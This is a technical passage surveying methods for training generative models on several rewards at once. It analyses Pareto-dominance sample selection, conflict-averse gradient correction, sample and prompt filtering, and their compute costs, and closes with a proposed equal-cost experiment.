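Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, object that MGDA may stop at a compromise the user never asked for. Their method, RACO, starts from the user's weights instead. It trains on fixed preference pairs, with a separate DPO loss for each objective, so it needs no reward models.

At each step, RACO computes the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_k w_k g_k$ and adds a correction that helps the objective that is improving least. The correction's length is a fraction $c < 1$ of that of $g_0$. RACO is based on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which can overcorrect in favor of an objective with a low weight. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for it.

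With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same two gradients as before, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), give a weighted gradient of (−0.2, 0.8). Following it would lower the first reward. With $c$ at 0.4, the correction is about (0.33, 0), and the update becomes (0.13, 0.80). The first reward then rises at a rate of 0.13 instead of falling at 0.20, while the second rises at 0.74 instead of 0.90. The cap has no effect here because the whole correction comes from one gradient.

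RACO's correction is always shorter than $g_0$, the gradient of the weighted loss, so it can't cancel $g_0$. Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. RACO therefore changes the path of training and may lead to a better critical point, but training on the weighted loss could also stop at any trade-off RACO converges to.

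The path taken during training still seems to affect which trade-offs a model reaches. Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short, using about 93,000 preference pairs. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, a weighted sum of the losses generally improved the favored objective at the expense of the other, whereas RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front across five weightings on two models. These scores measure how strongly a model prefers the right summary in a pair, and choosing a summary is easier than writing one. When judge models scored newly written summaries, RACO also had better fronts for quality and faithfulness.

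The safety results were more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two baselines on four models, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with 53% to 77% of the votes. With equal weights, it won five and received 47% to 49% of the votes in the other three. The percentages are consistent with 166 votes per comparison, which would give a standard error of about four points, so the closest results could be due to chance.

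Capping the correction mattered most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Without the cap, CAGrad put much of its correction on the objective with the lower weight, and both objectives scored worse. At equal weights, the cap made little difference.

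## How many samples are discarded and how the update changes

Parrot and POCA discard dominated samples, but neither fixes how many. The number depends on the group size, the number of rewards and how closely the rewards agree. For independent rewards without ties, a short derivation gives the average number discarded.

### The expected number of survivors

Let $E(N,m)$ be the average size of the non-dominated set among $N$ samples with $m$ rewards. The argument goes back to Bentley, Kung and colleagues in 1978. Sort the samples by the first reward, best first. Only the $k-1$ samples above the $k$-th can dominate it, because it beats all the others on that reward. It survives if none of those above it also beats it on every remaining reward, so it has to be non-dominated among the first $k$ samples on the other $m-1$ rewards. Since the rewards are independent, the $k$-th sample is as likely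 to pass this test as any of the $k-1$ above it, and its chance is $E(k,m-1)/k$. Adding up the chances gives

$$E(N,m) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{E(k,\,m-1)}{k}, \qquad E(N,1) = 1$$

With two rewards this is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. The table gives the average number of survivors and their share of the group:

| Rewards | 4 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 (52%) | 3.4 (21%) | 6.1 (2%) |
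| 3 | 2.9 (72%) | 6.5 (41%) | 19.6 (8%) |
| 4 | 3.4 (85%) | 9.5 (59%) | 43.7 (17%) |
| 6 | 3.8 (96%) | 13.6 (85%) | 115.0 (45%) |
| 8 | 4.0 (99%) | 15.2 (95%) | 183.8 (72%) |

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the usual large-sample approximation for the number of Pareto points among $N$ samples with $m$ rewards, $(\ln N)^{m-1}/(m-1)!$. The formula shows how quickly the Pareto set grows with each added reward, but it is too low for batches of this size, giving 28 instead of 44 for 256 samples and four rewards.

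The recursion agrees well with measurements on artificial problems. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, drew random solutions to problems that assign random scores to bit strings. In sets of ten, about 30% were non-dominated with two objectives (the recursion gives 29%), 50% with three (51%), over 70% with four (69%) and over 90% with six (89%).

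If POCA's three rewards were independent, the non-dominated set and the bottom set would each average 6.5 of its 16 images. By numerical integration, about 1.3 images would be in both sets, so POCA would keep about 11.7 images on average and drop about 4.3. Fan and colleagues don't report how many images POCA actually drops.

These are averages, and the count varies by group. With two rewards, the $k$-th sample survives with probability $1/k$, independently of the others, so a group of 16 averages 3.4 survivors with a standard deviation of 1.3. Both Parrot and POCA divide by the number of samples they keep, so under Parrot an image that survives with one other counts two and a half times as much as one that survives with four others. In one of every 16 groups, on average, a single image is best on both rewards, and the whole update comes from that image.

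### Selection fades as rewards are added

If the rewards are independent, each comparison between two samples is a coin toss, so one of the two dominates the other with probability $1/2^{m-1}$, which halves with every added reward. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, count the expected number of dominating pairs in a whole group as

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2^m}$$

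A group of 16 samples scored on eight rewards contains an average of 0.94 pairs in which one sample dominates the other. With 256 samples, the average is about one pair at 16 rewards. In general, dominated samples become rare once the number of rewards reaches about twice the base-2 logarithm of the group size. Squaring the group size therefore only doubles the number of rewards that selection can handle.

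With eight rewards, POCA would keep nearly all of its 16 images and become ordinary GRPO on the weighted sum. Parrot would reinforce almost every image, and CaPO would find no training pairs for many prompts. This undercuts one of the main reasons for using dominance. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing weights because they get harder to tune as rewards are added, but adding rewards also makes selection by dominance weaker.

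Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered this problem long before those working on image generators did. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces* (2020) describes it as a loss of selection pressure, because almost every member of the population is non-dominated when there are many objectives.

### Agreement and conflict between rewards

Parrot scores batches of 256 images with four rewards and finds that 20% to 30% of the images are non-dominated. The expected share is 17% for four independent rewards and 30% for five. Parrot's share is probably higher than 17% because its rewards conflict somewhat.

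Two extreme cases show how this works. If two of the four rewards ranked the batch identically, the four would act like three and only 8% of the images would survive. If two rewards ranked it in exactly opposite orders, no image could dominate another and all 256 would survive. Between these extremes, suppose two rewards are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. One of two samples then dominates the other with probability

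$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The probability that one sample in a pair dominates the other is one half when the rewards are independent, two thirds when their correlation is 0.5, and one third when it is −0.5. For the six example images, where the correlation is −0.51, the predicted number of dominating pairs is five out of 15, and the actual number is six.

Correlation between rewards affects the non-dominated share much more in large sets with many rewards. In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) scored all 262,144 strings of 18 bits on artificial objectives with adjustable correlation. With five objectives, the non-dominated share fell from about 10% at a correlation of −0.2 to about 0.001% when the objectives nearly agreed. With two objectives, it fell only from about 0.01% to 0.001% over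 the full range of correlations.

Two rewards can be perfectly opposed, but three or more can't all be perfectly opposed to one another. Verel and colleagues note that if all pairs of $m$ objectives have the same correlation, that correlation can't be below $-1/(m-1)$, or −0.33 for four objectives. Parrot's excess over 17% is an average over pairs of rewards that may differ widely. For example, aesthetics and human preference might well agree, and then some other pairs must conflict more strongly to produce the measured share.

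### What selection favors

Let $q$ be the probability that a fresh sample from the policy dominates sample $x$. In a group of $N$, sample $x$ survives if none of the other $N-1$ dominates it, which has probability

$$S(x) = (1-q)^{N-1}$$

Ilienko and Jin use the same formula for random points in a cube, where $q$ is the product of a point's coordinates. Apart from the division by the number of survivors, Parrot's expected update therefore replaces each reward $r_k(x)$ with $r_k(x)\,S(x)$. This gives the following chances of survival:

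| Chance that a fresh sample dominates $x$ | 4 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% | 86% | 8% |
| 5% | 86% | 46% | about 0% |
| 25% | 42% | 1% | about 0% |

Group size changes the objective as well as the amount of noise. A sample with $q$ of 1% usually survives in a group of 16 but is usually discarded in a group of 256. In a group of four, dominance removes only clearly inferior samples, while in a group of 256, it leaves few samples except those closest to the policy's own Pareto front. In GRPO, by contrast, a larger group improves the estimate of the mean, but a sample that is well above average stays well above average.

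Adding samples to a group can remove $x$ from the non-dominated set or the bottom set, but can never put it back in either. GD²PO's sign filter can change its decision about a sample in either direction as the group grows. With three independent rewards, POCA would keep about 73% of a group of 16 but at most 15% of a group of 256, so a comparison between POCA and a weighted sum at one group size may not hold at another.

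Larger groups make selection stricter and also tilt it towards extreme samples. With independent rewards, $q$ is the product of the shares of samples that beat $x$ on each reward. For example, an all-rounder might be at the top 10% mark on both of two rewards, and a specialist at the top 1% mark on one and exactly in the middle on the other. Their values of $q$ are 1% and 0.5%. In a group of 16, the all-rounder survives 86% of the time and the specialist 93%. In a group of 256, those rates fall to 8% and 28%. Most people would probably prefer the all-rounder, which also has the higher equally weighted sum of percentile ranks.

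For POCA, let $b$ be the probability that $x$ dominates a fresh sample. POCA keeps $x$ with probability

$$(1-q)^{N-1} + (1-b)^{N-1} - (1-q-b)^{N-1}$$

where the last term removes the double counting of samples that are in both sets. An image that is exactly in the middle on every independent reward has $q = b = 1/2^m$. In a group of 16, POCA keeps such an image 3% of the time with two rewards, 26% with three and 62% with four. So the description of POCA as learning from the best and worst images fits two rewards well, three rewards roughly and four rewards poorly.

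A method could use dominance without making group size part of the objective by using the share of the other samples that dominate $x$. This share estimates $q$, and a larger group only makes the estimate more precise. GPDPO does something similar for the answers that its filter drops, since each one's push is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which averages $(N-1)(b-q)$. The factor $N-1$ is the same for every sample, so it affects only the size of the push. Selection instead depends only on whether any sample dominates $x$, so one dominating sample has the same effect as fifteen.

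### Zeroing with and without a baseline

Parrot sets the reward of a dominated image to zero, while POCA sets the advantage of an unselected image to zero. These operations can have opposite effects on the update. Parrot uses positive rewards and no baseline, so zeroing a reward removes an update that would have made the image more likely. With group-mean advantages, zeroing the advantage of a below-average image removes an update that would have made it less likely. Group-mean advantages are now typical, as Zeng, Zhou and colleagues note in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025).

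Most dominated samples are below average. In a group of 16 with three independent rewards, 9.5 samples are dominated on average. About eight samples have below-average total rewards, and therefore negative advantages, and about seven of those are dominated. Training only on the non-dominated samples therefore discards most of the updates that would make low-reward samples less likely.

For the six example images, the table uses the equal-weight sum as the reward and keeps only A, B and C. To make the columns comparable, each is in units of the group's standard deviation and has its own mean subtracted, which leaves the expected update roughly unchanged. The table omits the division by the number of images kept.

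| Image | No selection | Reward set to zero, no baseline | Advantage set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | +1.88 | −0.49 |
| B | +1.13 | +3.23 | +0.86 |
| C | +0.68 | +2.78 | +0.41 |
| D | +0.23 | −2.63 | −0.26 |
| E | −2.03 | −2.63 | −0.26 |
| F | +0.23 | −2.63 | −0.26 |

Without a baseline, selection pushes D, E and F down equally hard, as in the earlier Parrot example. With group-mean advantages, selection removes most of the pressure against E, the worst image in the group, so that E is pushed down no harder than D. Parrot's rule also makes A more likely because A survived selection, whereas the group-mean version makes A less likely because its weighted sum is below average.

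In one POCA experiment, Fan and colleagues tested one-sided selection as a stand-in for Parrot. They set advantages to zero within GRPO, which weakened the push against bad images, whereas Parrot's rule would have strengthened it. Their version's failure to beat the weighted sum is therefore weak evidence about Parrot's own update. It does help explain why adding the bottom set improved lettering, because that set contains the samples with the strongest negative advantages, such as E.

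The effect of setting rewards to zero also depends on where zero lies on the scale. If every score in the example were lower by 1, A, B and C would have −0.50, −0.35 and −0.40. The ranking and the non-dominated set would stay the same, but the three selected images would get downward pushes while the dominated ones got none, so training would shift probability towards D, E and F. Parrot avoids this because its four scores are positive. The correctness reward in the tool-calling experiments runs from −3 to 3, and there the same rule could train the model towards the answers it was supposed to discard. Subtracting the group mean before zeroing prevents this reversal but weakens the push against bad samples.

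### Noise and near-ties

A tiny change in one score can decide whether a sample stays in the update. For example, images C and F tie on prompt match. If the prompt-match model added even a tiny random error to each score, F would score higher than C on that reward half the time. C would then no longer dominate F, however large C's lead in beauty. No other image dominates F, so F would join the non-dominated set.

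Samples like F, which are dominated by exactly one other sample, are common. Their average number is $E(N,m) - E(N,m-1)$, by the same argument that gave $E(N,m)$. For 16 samples and three rewards this is 3.1, or about a third of the dominated samples, and reversing a single comparison can return any of them to the non-dominated set. For 256 samples and four rewards it is 24 out of 212, so most of the discarded samples in a batch like Parrot's are dominated by more than one other sample.

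Adding rewards makes dominance rarer and more sensitive to noise. If noise independently reverses the comparison on each reward with probability 10%, a true dominance relation is still observed 81% of the time with two rewards but only 43% of the time with eight.

Fewer images are non-dominated when they tie exactly on one reward than when their scores on it differ slightly. If all 16 images in a POCA group spelled the requested word correctly, they would tie on lettering, and an average of 3.4 would be non-dominated on the other two rewards. If the lettering scores instead differed randomly by amounts too small to matter, the average would be 6.5, even though the images would be equally good in both cases.

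Near-ties are a practical concern for POCA because small differences may often decide comparisons on two of the three rewards in its dominance test, CLIP and HPS. Fan and colleagues report in their supplementary material that both scores are concentrated in a narrow band between the 20th and 80th percentiles across the training set.

Suppose, as the worst case, that the CLIP and HPS rankings within a group were pure noise. By the first step of the derivation, the image with the $k$-th best lettering would be non-dominated with probability $E(k,2)/k$. In a group of 16, that is 34% for the image with the eighth-best lettering and 21% for the one with the worst. One-sided selection would therefore keep the image with the worst lettering in about one group out of five, and Parrot's rule would then reinforce it for CLIP and HPS scores that were high by chance. POCA always keeps this image, because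 an image that beats no other on lettering can't dominate any, but the weighted sum then determines whether the update makes the image more or less likely.

Rounding the scores is a simple remedy. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces* compares two solutions on five costs to minimize. The first scores 450, 523, 651, 733 and 869, and the second scores 453, 510, 621, 703 and 870. The second is clearly better on three costs but worse by 3 and 1 on the others, so neither dominates. After dividing by 1,000 and rounding to two decimals, they tie on the first and last costs, and the second solution dominates. Rounding the objectives improved the results of Deb and colleagues' genetic algorithm on 21 of 30 problems with many objectives.

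For image rewards, the rounding step could be about as large as the reward model's typical error, so that differences within the noise count as ties. However, two nearly equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Each reward also needs its own step, and a coarse step makes a reward matter less often, much as a low weight does. Choosing the steps therefore brings back part of the choice of weights that dominance was meant to avoid.

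## What discarded samples are worth and what they cost

Selection by dominance can depend on tiny score differences, so it matters how much a policy would have learned from the discarded samples. Experiments with several rewards rarely isolate the effect of discarding them. Single-reward experiments give clearer evidence, although most of them discard wrong answers or low-scoring samples rather than dominated ones.

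### Training only on correct answers

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which draws several answers to a problem, discards the wrong ones and trains the policy to repeat the rest. A variant, RAFT++, adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses. They also tested Reinforce, a policy gradient without a baseline, which gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer −1. RAFT and GRPO drew four answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

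| Method | Answers that affect the update | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Right answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Right answers | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | All, unless the whole group scores alike | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | All, unless the whole group scores alike | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ discards every wrong answer and came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other. Reinforce learns from every answer and did worse than RAFT++ on both. Xiong and colleagues traced much of the gap to problems where all the sampled answers were wrong. Every answer to such a problem gets a reward of −1, and the resulting updates cancel out on average, so these problems mostly add noise. GRPO gives these answers an advantage of zero. Reinforce-Rej differs from Reinforce only in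 dropping problems whose sampled answers are all wrong or all right, and it matched GRPO.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the entropy of its outputs fell quickly and GRPO later overtook it. Keeping wrong answers therefore seems to matter more late in training than early on.

These results support discarding bad samples more than discarding dominated ones. RAFT keeps every answer that passes an exact correctness check. Parrot drops 70% to 80% of its images, including some, like D, that are better than average.

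### Why the outputs become less varied

Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. One group contains an algebra solution and some wrong answers, but no geometry. Training could multiply the weight of the algebra solution by 1.65, or divide the weight of the wrong answers by 1.65, and then rescale the three probabilities so that they sum to 1:

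| | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Algebra made more likely | 41.4% | 8.4% | 50.2% |
| Wrong answers made less likely | 39.3% | 13.1% | 47.6% |

Making one right answer more likely raises accuracy about as much as making wrong answers less likely. But it also takes probability from every other answer, including right answers that the group happened to miss, whereas making wrong answers less likely gives probability to all the alternatives. A group of four would miss the geometry solution 66% of the time.

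When a group does include geometry, training on right answers makes geometry more likely, so its gains and losses roughly balance on average. But the random changes still accumulate and reduce the variety of methods. In an extreme case, each round refits the policy completely to four right answers. The expected share of each method stays the same, but the chance that two right answers use different methods falls by a quarter each round, to about 6% of its original value after ten rounds. Real updates are much smaller, so variety is lost more slowly. Problems that the policy always solves add to the loss under RAFT, which reinforces all four answers even though there is nothing left to correct.

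With several rewards, the policy could lose a whole trade-off this way. If it stops producing beautiful images that match the prompt only moderately, later groups won't contain any for a selection rule to keep.

Negative updates can reduce variety too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, use an approximation for the change in a policy's entropy $H$ after one update of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x),\, A(y)\big)$$

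The formula applies to a simple policy that stores a separate number for each possible choice, and to an idealized form of the policy gradient. Entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages. It also falls when unlikely answers have negative advantages, because lowering their probability concentrates it on answers that were already likely.

If the first five answers to a problem are all wrong, EFRame draws 20 more at a higher temperature so that unlikely answers come up more often. If one of the 20 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 4.36 and each of the 19 wrong answers −0.23, so the wrong answers together have as much influence as the right one. EFRame discards the wrong answers and stores the right ones for reuse. This removes over 95% of the extra answers. On easier problems, it learns from both right and wrong answers.

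On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, EFRame raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, but each step took 35% longer. When Wang and colleagues removed the filter, performance on the training problems rose quickly but test accuracy hardly improved. When they kept the filter but removed the stored answers, the model did worse than with plain GRPO, so discarding wrong answers helped only when the system also reused correct ones.

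### How much to discard

A method can preserve variety by choosing some of the samples it keeps at random. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) scored images with a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt. They generated 16 images and trained on four, some of them the highest scorers and the rest chosen at random from the others. A 3.8-billion-parameter image model trained this way scored 84.7% on GenEval. It scored 83.5% when they generated only four images and used them all, and also when they generated more and kept four with widely spread scores.

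They then varied how many images they drew and kept:

| Images drawn | Four kept | Eight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.9% | |
| 16 | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| 32 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| 64 | 83.4% | 83.7% |

Keeping a quarter of the images gave the best result in each column, which may be a real pattern. But the other three settings that kept four images did slightly worse than drawing four and using them all, even though they generated two to sixteen times as many images. The scores are consistent with a test of 320 to 400 images per category, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about one point, and the gain from 83.5% to 84.7% could easily be chance. Feng and colleagues also report no run that drew 16 images and trained on all of them, so any benefit could come from the larger group instead of the selection.

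The results also depended on whether the baseline was computed before or after discarding images. Using the mean and standard deviation of the four kept images gave 84.7%, while using those of all 16 gave 83.4%. This gap is also close to what chance would produce, but it has a plausible explanation. Most of the kept images score above the mean of all 16, so with that baseline the update mainly raises probabilities. With the mean of the four as the baseline, some of the kept images get negative advantages again.

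POCA computes advantages from the whole group before it selects samples. If a method kept only A, B and C from the six example images and then recomputed the advantages from their equal-weight scores, A would get −1.34, B +1.07 and C +0.27. The policy would then learn which of the three is best, and dropping D, E and F would no longer make them less likely.

Instead of the reward, a selection rule can use a sample's effect on later training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing a sample would change the policy several rounds later. Its filter, RINSE, trains with PPO for up to five rounds, discards the samples with the most harmful estimated effects, then returns to the start of those rounds and trains again on the rest. The paper found that some samples that looked harmful after one round were helpful later. Dominance can't detect these delayed effects because it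 compares only the scores within one group.

The experiments tested discard ratios of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% on two simulated robots. The ratio seems to be a share of only the samples estimated to be harmful, so at 100% the helpful ones remain. Ratios of 10% to 20% worked best. For the ant robot, every ratio above zero beat standard PPO. For the cheetah robot, ratios of 50% and 100% ended below standard PPO. Some samples that the filter marked as harmful were therefore worth keeping, perhaps because the estimates are noisy or because the effects of many removals don't add up. The 0% run is standard PPO, apparently without the second round of training, so part of the gain at low ratios may come from training twice.

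The same filter also worked on a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. With a discard ratio of 10%, the model learned to write less toxic text more than three times as fast as with standard training, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long. GD²PO discarded 9% to 14% of answers, about as much as the best robot settings, and Parrot discards far more. But RINSE picks samples by their estimated harm, so its best ratio may not suit a rule based on conflict or dominance.

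### Prompts whose samples all score alike

Dropping a whole prompt is different from dropping some of its samples, because a prompt whose samples all get the same reward gives GRPO no reward signal to lose. Decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO), a training method for language models, therefore keeps a prompt only if

$$0 < \text{number of right answers} < G$$

where $G$ is the group size. It draws extra prompts to make up for those it drops, and trains on every answer to the prompts it keeps.

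This makes each batch more informative, but it doesn't clearly improve the final model. In the RubricRL experiments, the model scored 83.3% on GenEval with DAPO's rule and 83.5% without it. In the EFRame experiments, DAPO scored 49.1% on Geometry3K and GRPO scored 50.8%, though that version of DAPO also used different clipping and penalized long answers.

Prompt filtering can save a lot of training compute. For a model that takes text, images, video and sound, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report*, drew four answers to each candidate prompt before reinforcement learning began. They kept the prompt only if the answers received at least two different rewards:

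| Training data | Prompts removed | Estimated GPU-hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.0% | 1,239 |
| Images and text | 44.2% | 416 |
| Video | 69.8% | 530 |
| Mixed media | 57.7% | 502 |

The filter avoided an estimated total of about 2,688 GPU-hours of training, but this figure apparently doesn't subtract the compute used to draw and score four answers for every candidate prompt. The ablation also includes no accuracy result for a model trained on the unfiltered prompts.

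Four answers are too few to tell whether a prompt is useless. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers score alike with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Chance of a right answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | about 0% | about 0% |

A filter that samples four answers per problem and drops problems with no correct answer would remove about two thirds of the problems that the policy solves 10% of the time. Most of these would have produced a useful signal in a group of 16 answers. Filtering only once, before training, also removes problems that are too hard at first but would become useful as the policy improves. DAPO avoids this by repeating the filtering each time it draws a prompt.

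Graded rewards are rarely exactly equal, so a filter that discards batches with little variation needs a threshold. In *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning*, Subbaraman, Li and colleagues (2025) track the spread of rewards within each batch of images and redraw a batch if its spread falls in the lowest 10% of recent values. (One passage describes the opposite rule, but the algorithm and the ablation both redraw batches with little spread.) Higher thresholds made the reward noisier during training.

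With several rewards, a prompt may be uninformative on one and informative on another. If every answer is wrong but the lengths differ, a filter on the total reward keeps the prompt, while a filter on correctness alone would drop it. A dominance check differs from both filters. If no sample in a group dominates another, CaPO would form no pairs, but the reward vectors can still be very different, and GRPO on a weighted sum would then learn from the group.

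### The cost of a sample

Suppose generating a sample costs 1 unit, scoring it costs 0.1 and updating the policy on it costs 3. An update on an image typically costs more than generation because it runs the network over the same denoising steps and also computes gradients, which takes about twice as much computation again. If a method keeps a fraction $f$ of its samples and skips the update for the rest, then

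$$\text{cost per generated sample} = 1.1 + 3f, \qquad \text{cost per sample learned from} = \frac{1.1}{f} + 3$$

If the method discards no samples, the cost per sample generated and the cost per sample used for learning are both 4.1. If it keeps a quarter of the samples, the cost per sample generated falls to 1.85, but the cost per sample used for learning rises to 7.4.

Compute per generated sample matters when the policy would have learned almost nothing from the dropped samples. In that case, a method that keeps a quarter of its samples gets nearly the same update for 45% of the compute. If the quality of the update depends on how many samples it contains, the relevant measure is compute per training sample. On a fixed budget, the method can generate 2.2 times as many samples but trains on only 55% as many, so it does better only if the policy learns at least 1.8 times as much from a kept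 sample as from an average sample in the whole group.

The six example images show how much this depends on which samples go. As a rough measure of what an image teaches, take the absolute value of its GRPO advantage under equal weights:

| Images in the update | Cost | Share of total advantage | Cost divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 24.6 | 100% | 24.6 |
| A, B, C and E (both sets, as in POCA) | 18.6 | 90% | 20.7 |
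| A, B and C (non-dominated set) | 15.6 | 45% | 34.7 |

Dropping D and F saves more than it loses. Dropping E as well saves another 3 units but loses 45% of the total, because E, the worst image, has the largest advantage in absolute value. This measure relies on the weighted sum being a good guide to what the policy should learn, which supporters of dominance would dispute.

Discarding a sample saves no compute time if the software sets its advantage to zero but still runs the update. The balance between generation and updating can be quite different for text, because a language model generates an answer one token at a time but can process all its tokens at once during the update. If generation took 3 units of time and updating took 1, keeping a quarter of the samples would lower the time per generated sample only from 4.1 to 3.35 units, and would raise the time per sample learned from to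 13.4.

Similar arithmetic applies to filtering prompts in advance. With the original figures and four answers per prompt, the filter uses 4.4 units on every candidate prompt. If it removes 74% of them and training goes through the rest once, the total is about 8.7 units per candidate. Without the filter, a program that skips zero-advantage updates would use about 7.5. The filter lowers the total if training goes through the prompts at least twice, or if the program would otherwise run those zero-advantage updates.

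*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that when a model rarely solves a problem, rejection sampling needs many attempts for each answer it accepts. At a 2% success rate, it needs 50 attempts on average, so each correct answer takes 58 units of compute, including the update.

Claims about efficiency also depend on what researchers count. Gupta and colleagues define sample efficiency by the number of training prompts. On a test of color accuracy, their method scored 0.786 with four images per prompt, compared with 0.682 for PPO with one. With two images per prompt it scored 0.679, no better than PPO. They acknowledge that generating more images takes more computation, so the method that is most efficient per prompt may not be the fastest to train.

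### Using samples more than once

If a method keeps a fraction $f$ of its samples and makes $u$ passes over each kept sample, it uses $1.1 + 3fu$ units of compute per generated sample, or $1.1/(fu) + 3$ per pass over a sample. Four passes over a quarter of the samples use 4.1 units per generated sample, the same as one pass over all of them. Reuse therefore makes up for the lost updates but not for the lost variety, since the policy trains on the same few samples repeatedly.

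Old samples also become less useful as the policy changes. A plain policy gradient can use each sample only once, whereas the probability ratio and clipping in PPO and GRPO allow some reuse. In three runs per method, Gupta and colleagues found that PPO beat a plain policy gradient with a baseline on color (0.68 against 0.64), shape (0.57 against 0.53) and texture (0.69 against 0.67). Subbaraman and colleagues, however, got their best results with one update per batch, though this required generating more images.

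Reusing stored answers, as EFRame does, seems most worthwhile when correct answers are rare. At a 2% success rate, getting a new correct answer takes 58 units, while another pass over an old one takes 3, so even a somewhat outdated answer may be worth reusing. An ordinary sample takes only 4.1 units to replace and use, so reuse saves little and a fresh sample is probably better.

A reused sample that was non-dominated in its original group may be dominated by the policy's current samples. A program that stores reward vectors can compare old samples with new ones without generating or scoring anything again. It could also store the vectors of discarded samples to enlarge the comparison groups with almost no extra computation, though larger groups make selection stricter.

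### A comparison at equal cost

None of the experiments on Pareto selection described so far holds computing cost equal while changing only which samples enter the update. Such an experiment would use the same starting model, prompts, reward models and weighted-sum advantages throughout. With independent rewards, POCA would keep about 12 of 16 images. At the costs above, that is about 54 units per group, which would also pay for 13 images with no discarding. The versions to compare would be:

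| Selection rule | Images drawn | Images in the update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 |
| Non-dominated and bottom sets | 16 | about 12 |
| Highest and lowest weighted sums | 16 | 12 |
| Random | 16 | 12 |

Discarding samples would be worthwhile if the Pareto version beat the version with no selection. To show that dominance itself helps, the Pareto version would also have to beat the version that keeps the images with the highest and lowest weighted sums. Comparing against the random version would show how much of any gain comes from measuring the baseline on 16 images instead of 13. Each version would need its own learning rate, because dividing by the number of kept images gives each image more weight when fewer are kept.

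The experiment would also need repeated runs. POCA's improvement in English lettering was 1.3 points. If the final accuracy of identical runs had a standard deviation of one point, a gain of that size would be about two standard errors with five runs per version. The experiment should also measure the variety of the images and score them with reward models that weren't used in training. Repeating it with groups of 64 would test much heavier discarding, since POCA would then keep at most 38% of the images.
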